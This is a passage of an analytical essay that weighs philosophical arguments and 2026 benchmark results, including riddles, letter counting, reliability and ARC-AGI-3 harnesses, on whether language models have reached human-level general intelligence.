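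Quattrociocchi and colleagues also stress that different processes can lead to similar behaviour. Pigeons trained to pick out photographs of people could do so with new pictures, but this doesn't show that they could reason abstractly. In a more recent study, people and language models judged the reliability of news sources, and their final classifications often matched. But when the evidence was mixed or incomplete, people often became less confident or withheld judgment, while the models tended to answer confidently. This difference in behaviour concerns ability, because judging evidence well requires noticing when there isn't enough of it.

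In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that there is no need to infer intelligence from what language models do, because their known mechanism is enough to explain it. Scientists don't fully understand how human minds work, but engineers built language models and know that they work by statistically predicting tokens (words or parts of words). To establish that a system is AGI, he says, someone would need evidence that its known mechanism can't fully explain its behaviour.

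No machine could meet that condition once its mechanism was completely known, and neither could people if neuroscientists ever finished explaining the brain. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) call the mistake behind many such arguments the "just an X" fallacy. A van Gogh painting is plant pigment suspended in oil, but it doesn't follow that it is just that. Likewise, a model may both predict tokens and solve problems, and it may have to solve a problem to predict the text of the solution. Knowing that a model predicts tokens doesn't tell us which problems it can solve. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* comment, told Johnson that researchers still lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

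### A table of every conversation

In 1981 Ned Block argued against the idea that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. He described an imaginary machine that behaves intelligently without being intelligent. To build it, programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour and keep those in which at least one side says only sensible things. To make the replies convincing, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

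A simple machine then stores the list. When the interrogator types a sentence, A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The interrogator types C, and the machine repeats the process with the conversations that begin with A, B and C. It can continue for the whole hour, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever reply. Maudlin uses this kind of look-up table to argue against Chen and colleagues.

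Nobody could build such a machine. Block takes an estimate that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words and supposes, arbitrarily, that 10^15 of them make sense. There would then be (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, possible conversations of 100 such sentences, more than the number of particles in the universe. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber later calculated the limits that physics places on a memorising machine. According to *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), it could pass a Turing test of no more than a few seconds.

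Block answers that he needs only a logically possible machine, because he is refuting a claim about what intelligence is. That is a good answer to anyone who defines intelligence as sensible behaviour. But Chen and colleagues need only the weaker claim that behaviour is good evidence of intelligence, and a machine that nobody can build doesn't weaken the evidence about machines that exist. Maudlin replies that language models prove that an unintelligent system can give generally good answers without being bigger than the visible universe. Used against Chen and colleagues, this reply begs the question, because they dispute that the models are unintelligent.

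Block also explains that by "intelligence" he means something like the possession of thought or reason, not the quality that makes one person more intelligent than another. If his machine really had a good reply to everything, it could do any task that consists of typing replies, for as long as its stored conversations lasted. The example therefore shows that a machine could have the ability without thinking. It doesn't show that the machine would lack the ability. (Not everyone accepts even Block's reason for denying that it thinks. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues against him that the relevant defect lies in the machine's linguistic behaviour and not in its internal processes.)

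Another of Block's examples does raise a doubt about ability. Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once and looks like a genius, but he is only copying each one's moves against the other. If one of them left, he could not keep playing at that level. A model that only repeated stored solutions would similarly fail on a problem nobody had solved. Its hidden method would matter because we could use it to predict how the model would perform in other conditions.

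Language models are far too small to hold a complete table of replies, like Block's machine, but they might approximate one by combining stored text with shallow rules. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this view and says that research into the models' internal computations has made it increasingly hard to defend.

Several commenters on Leiter Reports similarly say that models can produce new things by interpolating between examples they have seen, but can't extrapolate beyond them. One imagined a model writing a Beatles piece in the style of Webern but never writing "Eleanor Rigby". He also saw no evidence that models could produce original proofs, but the mathematical results of 2026 have since provided that evidence.

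Another commenter replied that the distinction between interpolation and extrapolation is hard to apply. Each input to a model has so many dimensions that almost any new input falls outside the region enclosed by the training examples, so by that standard models extrapolate nearly all the time. One person who thinks models only interpolate conceded that most of what people do, even in science, is interpolation. If so, this limitation would not prevent models from doing most human tasks.

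Block accepts that machines could be intelligent. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent just because their minds worked differently from ours. He also says that a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have an intelligence of its own, even though people had designed it. His argument rules out one way of producing sensible answers, whereas Maudlin wants the process that produces them to be suitably similar to ours.

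### Simulated intelligence and real ability

Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, accuses Chen and colleagues of assuming what they set out to prove. Their starting definition is a system that can do cognitive tasks, which is circular if "cognitive" means "requiring intelligence". He also thinks the definition is too broad to separate intelligence from mimicry, just as a miner who defines gold as a yellow metal can't use that definition to prove that he has found gold and not pyrite. Feser says that skill in mathematics, language and science follows from intelligence but isn't its essence, which he takes to be the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one proposition to another.

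The charge of circularity is easy to answer, because Chen and colleagues could list the tasks, such as proving a theorem or summarising a report, without calling them cognitive. The comparison with gold is a stronger objection, because a list of achievements doesn't by itself prove that a machine thinks. But people can tell gold from pyrite with a hammer, because gold flattens and pyrite shatters. Likewise, if imitation intelligence differs from real intelligence in ability, some task should reveal the difference.

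Feser denies that this is a question about the best explanation of the evidence. Audiences know that David Copperfield only simulates magic, because sleight of hand can't produce real magic. Feser thinks we likewise know that computers only simulate intelligence, because they respond to the physical properties of symbols and not to their meanings. More data or a better algorithm will make the simulation more convincing, but he thinks it will still be a simulation.

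The comparison with a conjuror fails for many tasks, because simulating the task produces the real result. A program that "simulates" adding up a bill produces the right total, whereas a conjuror who pretends to saw a woman in half doesn't cut her. Salvaggio denies that language models think, yet he accepts that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that codes. He thinks consoling a lonely person is different, because the machine can provide language but not presence. That may be right, but presence doesn't seem to be a cognitive ability.

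One of Feser's readers pointed out that machines that could do any job and make revolutionary discoveries would have huge consequences, whether or not their intelligence was real. Another asked him to name a task that computers will never be able to do because it requires intelligence. Someone else replied on his behalf that they had missed the point, that no simulation would amount to thinking, however impressive it was. If that is Feser's view, it is compatible with machines that can do everything people can do, and his argument is about understanding, not human-level ability. If he thinks that a simulation must always fall short somewhere, he is making a testable prediction.

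Cappelen and Dever defend the opposite view about understanding. They start from the observation that ChatGPT understands and answers questions. They argue that anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows about it, that anything that knows things also believes them, and that answering is an action, which requires intentions and goals. They conclude that ChatGPT has a mind much like ours. Feser would reject their first step, because he thinks the machine only seems to understand the question. But even if they are right, they haven't shown that ChatGPT has human-level ability. A six-year-old also answers questions, has beliefs and pursues goals, but can't do most adults' jobs.

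### Almost all tasks, or enough of them

Daniel Story's objection to what Chen and colleagues say about bodies points to a wider inconsistency. They first require "almost all" human cognitive tasks, but elsewhere they ask only for sufficient breadth and depth. *Turing cycles* finds a similar slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that makes people think of superintelligence and of robots such as C-3PO. These shifts could lead a reader who accepts the modest claim to believe a much larger one.

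The two standards can lead to different verdicts. The fact that nobody can do every cognitive task doesn't make every set of gaps acceptable. Suppose there are 100 everyday mental tasks, and each adult fails at about five of them, usually a different five. A machine that fails at 20 tasks that nearly every adult manages may still have plenty of breadth and depth, but it can't do almost all of what an adult can do. The three tiers mainly support the weaker standard, because they consist largely of conversation and expert feats and don't sample everyday tasks systematically. This objection concerns only human-level ability, and would remain even if everyone agreed that the models understood what they were saying.

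Chen and colleagues could reply that human beings are an example of general intelligence rather than a template for it, so an alien could be generally intelligent with gaps of its own. That is a reasonable use of the term. One commenter on Leiter Reports noticed their remarks about "alien" intelligence and thought they were not claiming that the models have human intelligence. But they ask about human-level intelligence in their title, and *Turing cycles* quotes them as saying that AI has core cognitive abilities at levels comparable to human intelligence. To defend that claim, they would have to show that the models' gaps are no worse overall than a person's, which would require some way of weighing one ability against another.

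Another commenter thought the bar was too low for systems with access to so much data, memory and energy. He said this was like firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing its path with a bird's, and announcing that we had achieved flight. Energy use alone is a poor reason to deny an ability, since aeroplanes use far more energy than birds and still fly. But a system's resources affect how much we can infer from its achievements. Recalling thousands of obscure facts is much weaker evidence of general ability in a machine that has taken in a large part of the internet than in a person, who has only a human memory.

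## When a failure shows that an ability is missing

Suppose Toby Walsh wins his wager, and somebody finds a question that an eight-year-old answers correctly and GPT-6 Astra gets wrong. That one mistake would not prove that Astra can't answer such questions, because people also fail at things they are able to do. For example, a good speller sometimes misspells a word.

### Performance and competence

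In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished what speakers know about their language (competence) from what they do with it on a particular occasion (performance). *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies this distinction to machines. A native English speaker who lets slip "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". People also get lost in sentences with several nested clauses because they run out of working memory, even though each clause follows rules they use every day. But an English speaker who understands nothing of a conversation in Mandarin lacks knowledge of the language.

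Psychologists tell these kinds of failure apart by removing a possible obstacle and testing again. Babies drop their toys as if they had no idea that things fall. But they stare longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface, so they apparently do expect things to fall and just have poor control of their hands. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers never learn to speak, but this might be because of their vocal tracts. Researchers therefore tried to teach sign language to Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee who lived with a human family. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which strengthened the evidence that he lacked the ability to learn a full language.

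Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, without mentioning knowledge. Performance doesn't always reflect competence, since a student can pass a test by cheating or fail it because of extreme nervousness. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers who study language models often question whether a success shows competence but seldom question whether a failure shows a lack of it.

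### What it takes to be unable

Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* gives a more exact account. Roughly, a model can do something if there are some conditions under which it reliably succeeds when it tries. It lacks the ability only if no such conditions exist. In their example, an expert on Ming vases doesn't lose his ability to spot forgeries when the lighting is poor. For a model, the conditions include the wording of the prompt and the software that turns the model's probabilities into text.

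"Trying" here means that aiming at the task is the best explanation of the output, not that the system performs an act of will. One way to check is to see whether the output changes when a relevant detail changes and stays the same when an irrelevant one does. If a user tells a model to answer 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34, the correct reply is no evidence that the model can add, because it would presumably also answer 57 for 24 + 34.

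The condition about trying also stops refusals from counting as failures, because refusing a task doesn't show that a model would do it badly. In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler (2026) put four leading models in control of a real Toyota Corolla on a slow course marked with cones in a car park. Whether the models would drive at all depended on the combination of the format of the tools' output and how the researchers described the task.

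Harding and Sharadin exclude prompts that contain the answer, because the model would then be copying rather than doing the task. A prompt that only warns the model about a trap is harder to classify. If only someone who already knows the answer could write it, part of the ability belongs to that person. A fair test of human-level ability can use any prompt or harness that someone could set up without knowing the answer.

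Nobody can try every possible set of conditions, so in practice a sceptic needs a failure that has survived the most plausible excuses. Four conditions cover most of them:

1. People do the task easily under the same conditions.
2. The failure survives rewording, more attempts, tools and a better harness.
3. The format in which the machine receives the input doesn't cause it.
4. It bears on general ability, not on a single quirk.

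Researchers can break the first condition without noticing. In one study, people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in nested sentences. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had seen only the sentences. As Millière and Rathkopf recount, Andrew Lampinen then added a few examples to the prompts, and the models matched or beat the people, even on sentences with deeper nesting.

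Allowing tools is fair because adults work with paper, calculators and computers, and we don't consider an accountant less able for using a spreadsheet. Time to reason matters too. Someone who can't do a long multiplication in her head may manage it with a pencil, and many language models do much better when they can write out intermediate steps before answering.

Explaining a failure at one ability sometimes reveals a failure at another. Taylor Webb and colleagues reported that language models equalled or beat the average person at puzzles that change ABC to ABE and ask for the same change to another string of letters. When Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell used an alphabet in a scrambled order, the models did worse, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles also required counting positions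 in the alphabet, which the models did badly unless they could run code. If so, the models may have been able to reason by analogy. But a human-level machine also has to be able to count, so the failure is still some evidence against a claim of AGI.

### Counting letters

For a long time, the standard example of a language model's failure was miscounting the Rs in "strawberry". A child who can read will count them correctly, but a language model doesn't receive the word as letters. Software first cuts the text into tokens, often whole words, and the model must have learned how each token is spelled. It is a little like asking someone to count the letters in a word she has heard but never seen written down.

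In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in eight models with downloadable weights. Several were almost always right about whether a word contained a given letter. Counting the characters in an English word was harder, especially when the word took up more tokens. Without extended reasoning, accuracy fell from 97.7% for words of one token to 46.2% for words of six or more. With reasoning, it fell from 100% to 75%. Random strings, which the software cuts into smaller pieces, were easier for the models than English words of the same length.

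The input format is therefore a large part of the problem, but probably not all of it. *CharBench* (2025) found that errors in counting a letter depended more on how often the letter occurred than on how the software had divided the word. Keeping a running count also seems to be hard for the models.

*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that by January 2026 the leading models answered the strawberry question correctly when asked it directly. But two months earlier, some of them still made mistakes on misspelled and made-up words, and there were signs that companies had trained their models on the strawberry question itself. Correcting a famous mistake this way doesn't show that a model has acquired the ability, any more than the original mistake showed that it lacked it.

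The weakness was still easy to find in small models in October 2026. Larni and colleagues tested models with at most 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, and found that larger models did better. Within one family, accuracy at counting characters rose from 70% to 96% as the models grew from 2 billion to 27 billion parameters. The hardest task was to copy out the characters between two numbered positions in a text of several hundred words. The best model succeeded 6.75% of the time, but few people would find the task easy without a computer.

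A model that can run code can count letters with a one-line program, and failing to count them without code has little bearing on most other tasks. So these failures are now very weak evidence that a leading system falls short of human level.

### Images altered to fool machines

An adversarial image is one altered or generated to make a machine misclassify it. Slight changes to a picture of an orange have led an image classifier to label it a power drill, and classifiers have confidently labelled a pattern that means nothing to people as a crossword puzzle. Many researchers took such errors as proof that machine vision is nothing like ours.

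Firestone replies that people and machines are rarely shown these images under the same conditions. A classifier receives the exact value of every pixel, while a person looks at a screen through eyes that blur fine detail. In one experiment, researchers designed the alterations to fool classifiers even after the images passed through a model of the human retina. The alterations then had to give a cat visibly doglike features, and people who saw the picture briefly tended to call it a dog too.

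The classifier that labeled a meaningless pattern a crossword puzzle also had to choose from a fixed list that didn't include "meaningless pattern". When Firestone and a colleague, Zhenglong Zhou, gave people a similarly restricted choice, participants picked the machine's label more often than chance. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* challenged their analysis, but its reviewers noted that agreement was still significantly above chance in the paper's new analysis.

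Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, doubts that the machines' answers are always mistakes. He cites experiments in which networks trained only on adversarial images classified ordinary ones well, which suggests that the networks were using real patterns that people can't see. This is a good reply to the claim that the networks had learned nothing real, but it helps less with another of Firestone's examples, in which a classifier labelled an overturned school bus on a snowy road a snowplough. Nobody had tampered with that picture, and people can easily see what it shows.

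These results come from image classifiers from 2021 or earlier, most of which could only label pictures, so they are a poor guide to what Astra can see. Someone who wanted to use adversarial images as evidence against a 2026 system's ability to see would have to test that system and let it describe the picture in its own words.

Firestone found one failure in machine vision that he thought superficial obstacles couldn't explain. Researchers had trained nine networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same or different, and all performed at or near chance. On one such problem, people needed six examples to learn the task, while the best network had learned nothing useful from a million. Ducklings can make similar judgments. He concluded that the difference between people and these networks was probably deep.

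Three years later, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* that certain networks of a newer design could learn the distinction and apply it almost perfectly to unfamiliar kinds of image. This is consistent with Firestone's conclusion, which he had limited to the networks that failed, but it refutes the broader inference that no neural network could do it. Even a failure that meets all four conditions is evidence only about the system that failed and others much like it.

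### Familiar puzzles with one detail changed

In an old riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The solution is that his horse is called Friday. If he leaves on Monday instead, there is nothing to explain, because Monday is three days after Friday. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) made 30 such pairs, each with a riddle and an altered version, and gave them to nine language models and 100 people.

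| | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles | All trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% | 67.9% |
| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% | 65.8% |

In 91% of their errors on the altered versions, the models looked for a trick that was no longer there. Memorisation seems to be part of the reason. When Fascendini and colleagues gave the models the first 40% of each original riddle, some could complete many of them almost word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version.

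This failure is much better evidence of a missing ability than letter counting is. The input format doesn't explain it, and choosing a method to suit the problem rather than its appearance is close to what people mean by general ability. But the comparison with people wasn't quite fair. The people had unlimited time, while the models answered without extended reasoning. Fascendini and colleagues also excluded the few human trials in which someone already knew the riddle, even though they suspected that familiarity had misled the models. People make similar mistakes when a question is too familiar. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two", even though they know the ark was Noah's.

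The models also differed widely. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 91% right across both kinds of riddle and usually recognised that an altered riddle needed a plain answer. Since one language model largely avoided the error, predicting text doesn't make the error unavoidable.

Another everyday puzzle shows how much the prompt can matter. A user wants to wash a car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, reports that every major model tested recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) attributes this to salience, since the question mentions the short distance but not the need to bring the car.

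Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times under each of six conditions. With no other instructions, the model was never right. It was right 85% of the time when Jo told it to set out the situation, the task, the action and the result before answering, although that instruction contains no information about cars. When Jo left out the instruction and supplied details such as where the car was parked, it was right only 30% of the time. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports a follow-up with Claude Sonnet 4.6. That model was right all 100 times when given the instruction alone, but between 0% and 30% of the time when the instruction was part of a real product's longer prompt.

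According to Harding and Sharadin, these models could answer the question. They presumably had the knowledge that a car has to be at the car wash, but often failed to use it unless something made them spell out the goal. People don't need such instruction, and in most jobs nobody is there to give it. The failure therefore counts against a model's ability to work alone, but doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge.

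Several leading models were still weak at altered puzzles in the first half of 2026, at least when they answered without extended reasoning. All the models in these studies came out before Astra. To use this kind of failure as evidence against Astra, a sceptic would need to test it on new puzzles with extended reasoning switched on, and compare its results with those of people who know the originals well.

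### Standards that people fail

Buckner uses the term "anthropofabulation" for judging animals or machines against an inflated picture of human ability. This has distorted research on apes. In some comparisons, children sat in the lap of someone they knew while chimpanzees faced strangers through a plastic screen. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a similar double standard in grammar tests, where researchers may excuse people's mistakes as performance errors but expect near-perfect accuracy from a model.

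Missing an easy riddle does not disprove general intelligence. According to the table, people got about a fifth of the altered riddles wrong, with no time limit and no trick to find. A critic has to measure how often people fail and compare the machine with that rate, rather than assume that people never fail.

Millière and Rathkopf distinguish two forms of anthropocentric bias: overlooking the obstacles that can make a competent model fail, and dismissing a model's successful method because people wouldn't use it. They accept that the opposite mistake of too readily attributing human abilities to machines may be more irresponsible, but they deny that one bias corrects the other. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point using the primatologist Frans de Waal's term "anthropodenial", the refusal to see human-like abilities in animals.

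A sceptic can reply that the pattern of errors matters as well as their number. In the riddle study, the models and the people had almost the same score but went wrong in opposite ways. Researchers can measure such differences by checking whether two groups fail on the same questions. Suppose a person and a model each get 80% right. If their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 64% of the questions and both wrong on 4%, so they will agree on 68%. Much higher agreement suggests that both find the same things hard, while agreement near 68% suggests that they find different things hard.

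An unfamiliar pattern of errors isn't in itself a sign of lower ability. People did badly at genuine riddles, which could fairly be called strange if machines were the standard. But a model whose errors all fall on one kind of task may be unable to do that kind of task at all, and an average score can hide this. Unfamiliar errors are also harder to guard against. A manager knows roughly which mistakes a tired employee makes and where to check for them, but has less idea where to check the work of a system that can prove a theorem and then advise someone to walk to the car wash when they need their car washed.

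### How often a system has to succeed

A model that gets 80% of a test right probably lacks an ability if it misses the same questions every time. If it misses different questions on each attempt, it can answer all of them, but not reliably.

Unreliability becomes a serious problem in long tasks. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and a single error makes the whole task fail. The agent then completes an n-step task with probability p^n. With 95% success per step, it finishes a ten-step task about 60% of the time.

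| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

Someone who watched only the 100-step job would think that an agent at 95% couldn't do it and that one at 99.9% could, although both nearly always get a single step right. A modest gain in reliability can therefore look like a new ability. (Researchers also measure directly how long a task an agent can finish.)

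In practice, errors often do less damage than this, because an agent may notice and correct them. If it corrects half of its mistakes, a 95% success rate per step effectively becomes 97.5%, and the chance of finishing ten steps rises from 60% to 78%. People make many mistakes in a day's work and still finish it, largely because they correct them. A system that can't detect its own mistakes needs to be far more accurate to do the same job.

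Repeated attempts at a single task raise a similar problem. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds at rebooking a flight 70% of the time. In three attempts, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.3^3, or about 97%, but its chance of three successes is 0.7^3, or 34%. On the coding tasks of *SWE Atlas* (2026), many models scored two to three times as high when they needed only one success in three attempts as when they needed all three.

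Researchers don't agree on which of these numbers measures ability. *SWE Atlas* treats succeeding at least once as a sign of capability and succeeding every time as reliability, whereas *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses the average success rate to measure capability. One success can't be enough to show ability if the number of attempts is unlimited, because a guesser who is right 1% of the time has a 63% chance of at least one correct answer in 100 attempts. Harding and Sharadin make the same point with an imaginary program that chooses its words at random. It could produce any correct answer by luck, but it has almost no abilities.

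How much reliability an ability requires depends on the task. A baseball player who gets a hit in three of every ten attempts is excellent, but a pharmacist who fills only seven of every ten prescriptions correctly can't do the job. For a claim about human-level ability, the natural standard is the success rate of competent people at the same task. The reliability required also depends on how easy it is to recognise a success. If a model produces 100 attempted proofs and one is right, a proof checker can pick it out, so the model and checker together can prove the theorem. Apart from the extra computation, that success is as good as one at the first attempt.

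In the driving test by Ramabadran and colleagues, each model had up to three attempts at the course. Astra finished it on its second attempt, and no other attempt by any model got past the halfway point. The car could keep moving while a model was thinking, but this was a fair difficulty, unlike the division of words into tokens, because responding in time is part of driving. Astra's success shows that it has some ability to steer a car around a slow course, but not that it can drive, since a learner who had got round a course of cones once, after failing the first time, would still be far from getting a licence.

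## Tests once taken as proof of absence and since passed

In March 2026 the best language models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small games that ordinary people can learn in a few minutes. Its makers concluded that AGI did not exist. Less than six months later GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, and the makers said they were still not claiming that AGI had arrived. Whether they changed their standard can only be judged from how the test works and what they said before any machine had passed it.

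### Intelligence as efficient learning

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills, not how good it is at the skills it already has. By this measure, someone who plays passable chess after a weekend has shown more intelligence than a program that has practised for millions of games, even though the program would beat her every time. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, applies the idea to AGI. According to its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), an AGI could learn every skill that people can, at least as efficiently as they do.

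A test of learning has to stop people and machines from relying on what they already know. Chollet's first attempt, ARC-AGI-1, uses puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the first grid has green lines on a black background. In the second, only the black areas that green lines completely enclose have turned yellow. The solver needs only basic ideas, such as that a shape has an inside and an outside. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old ones shouldn't help. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average.

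Language models made almost no progress on these puzzles for years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to a statement by Chollet quoted in Willison (2024). In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, an early model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Three months later the foundation released ARC-AGI-2, with puzzles that combine several rules and take people about five minutes. By November 2026 GPT-6.2 had scored 95.8% on these, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

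ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with 135 games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. A player has to discover by trial how to move through it, then how to deal with the guards, then how the patrols move. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the designers tried to avoid resemblance to existing video games.

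The score depends on how many actions the player needs. Let h be the number of actions that a typical successful person took to finish a level the first time they saw it, and a the number that the machine took. The machine's score for the level is

(h / a)²,

with a small allowance for beating the human figure. A machine that needs twice as many actions as a person gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. Levels it doesn't finish score zero, and later levels count for more than early ones.

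In practice the testers stop a machine after about five times the human number of actions, so any level it finishes earns roughly 4% or more. The top score at launch was 0.5%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 therefore finished at most about an eighth of the levels, weighted by their importance, because it didn't work out how to play, not just because it was slow.

### The makers' rule and the record

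Lukas Donkers, the first game developer hired for ARC-AGI-3, said in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that solving the benchmark would not show that AGI existed, but that while it remained unsolved, people could be "very confident that we don't have AGI". Gregory Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, called this a falsifiable claim, arguing that people can do these problems and AI can't, so there is no AGI. Both men treated success at the games as necessary for AGI but not sufficient. The foundation was blunter when it released its data on human players in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, writing "We do not yet have AGI" and calling the dataset "the receipt" for that claim.

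Donkers also believed that only a system built on a completely new paradigm, perhaps made by an unknown developer, would solve the benchmark, and that no big laboratory would solve it with money and computing power.

The table gives scores for 55 games that the foundation shows only to trusted partners. The scores come from the foundation's results page, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and a news report by Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The standard harness is the same for every model, while the other harness lets a model use its company's own way of managing memory.

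| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

On 4 December the foundation announced the results of its annual competition, in which teams submit systems that anyone can download and run offline. Four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%; the previous year's winner scored 24%. On ARC-AGI-3 the best team scored 72.56%, and the $700,000 prize for solving it is still unclaimed.

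Donkers's forecast was wrong at least about who would do it, since OpenAI is a well-known developer. The foundation was also wrong to expect that even a machine that could solve the games would need many more actions than a person. With OpenAI's own memory settings, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

### What the two harnesses change

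The standard ARC-AGI-3 harness shows a model the current state of the game and whatever it wrote down on earlier turns, but discards its private reasoning after every move. OpenAI's staff noticed this in July, when they were trying to understand why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, was so bad at simple games. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Sol had to work out the game afresh on each turn from a list of past moves and brief notes. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting the oldest part.

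OpenAI changed both settings by letting Sol keep its reasoning from one move to the next and having the older history summarised instead of deleted. Sol then scored 38.3% on the 25 public games, up from 13.3%, and produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI already used these settings in its own products, and the foundation's later tests of Astra with a provider's harness also relied on them.

The harness had an even larger effect on Astra's score. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than in the standard harness with reasoning at the maximum. But her title goes too far, because the same two settings had taken Sol only to 38.3%, and on easier games, so much of the improvement must have come from the model. She is right that people should not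 have compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, as many did, because those scores come from different harnesses. In the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement for two months.

In his reply to OpenAI, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that every customer can use. By that standard, the higher score is the one that bears on whether a human-level machine exists. People who play the games remember why they made their last move. If they had only a notebook in place of that memory, they would be in much the same position as a patient with severe amnesia.

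The standard harness is still useful for ranking models from different companies, and it shows how much a model can do with only its own notes. The foundation also says that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. That is a strange requirement for a human-level machine, since it is far from clear that people could meet it.

When a harness is built for the benchmark, however, its designers may have done some of the thinking. Researchers at Duke University wrote one for a few of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from zero to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the score was zero with or without it. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) reports more general success with a harness that makes a model write down each game's rules as a program, check the program against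 what happens, and use it to plan. With this harness, two Claude models scored 99% between them on the public games. The foundation has not verified this score, and it warns that public games prove little, since it has released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human players' moves. Even so, the result suggests that models older than Astra could do most of the work of solving the games once somebody had told them what method to use.

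### What the verdict of March was worth

In July, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* raised the possibility that the low scores were a passing artefact that better memory would remove. That was partly right, but memory can't account for everything. Sol was a stronger model than any on the list in March, and with its memory restored it still scored only 38.3%. Kamradt also described a failure that has little to do with forgetting. Early models would mistake the game for Battleships or Pac-Man and keep playing on that assumption, much as the models in the riddle study kept looking for a trick that was no longer there. So the models of March 2026 very probably did lack an ability that most adults have, and the foundation was right that they were not AGI.

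It was less accurate about the size of the gap. The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games. By this it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, not that any one person could finish them all. OpenAI estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a low figure, but a figure well below 100% is to be expected, because the scoring compares each player with people who finished the level, and many testers didn't.

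In July, the official scores were 7.8% for the machine and 100% for humans. With ordinary memory settings and the same games for both, the scores were 38.3% and 48%. The official scores gave reason to think the benchmark would last for years, but the narrower gap makes Astra's September result much less surprising.

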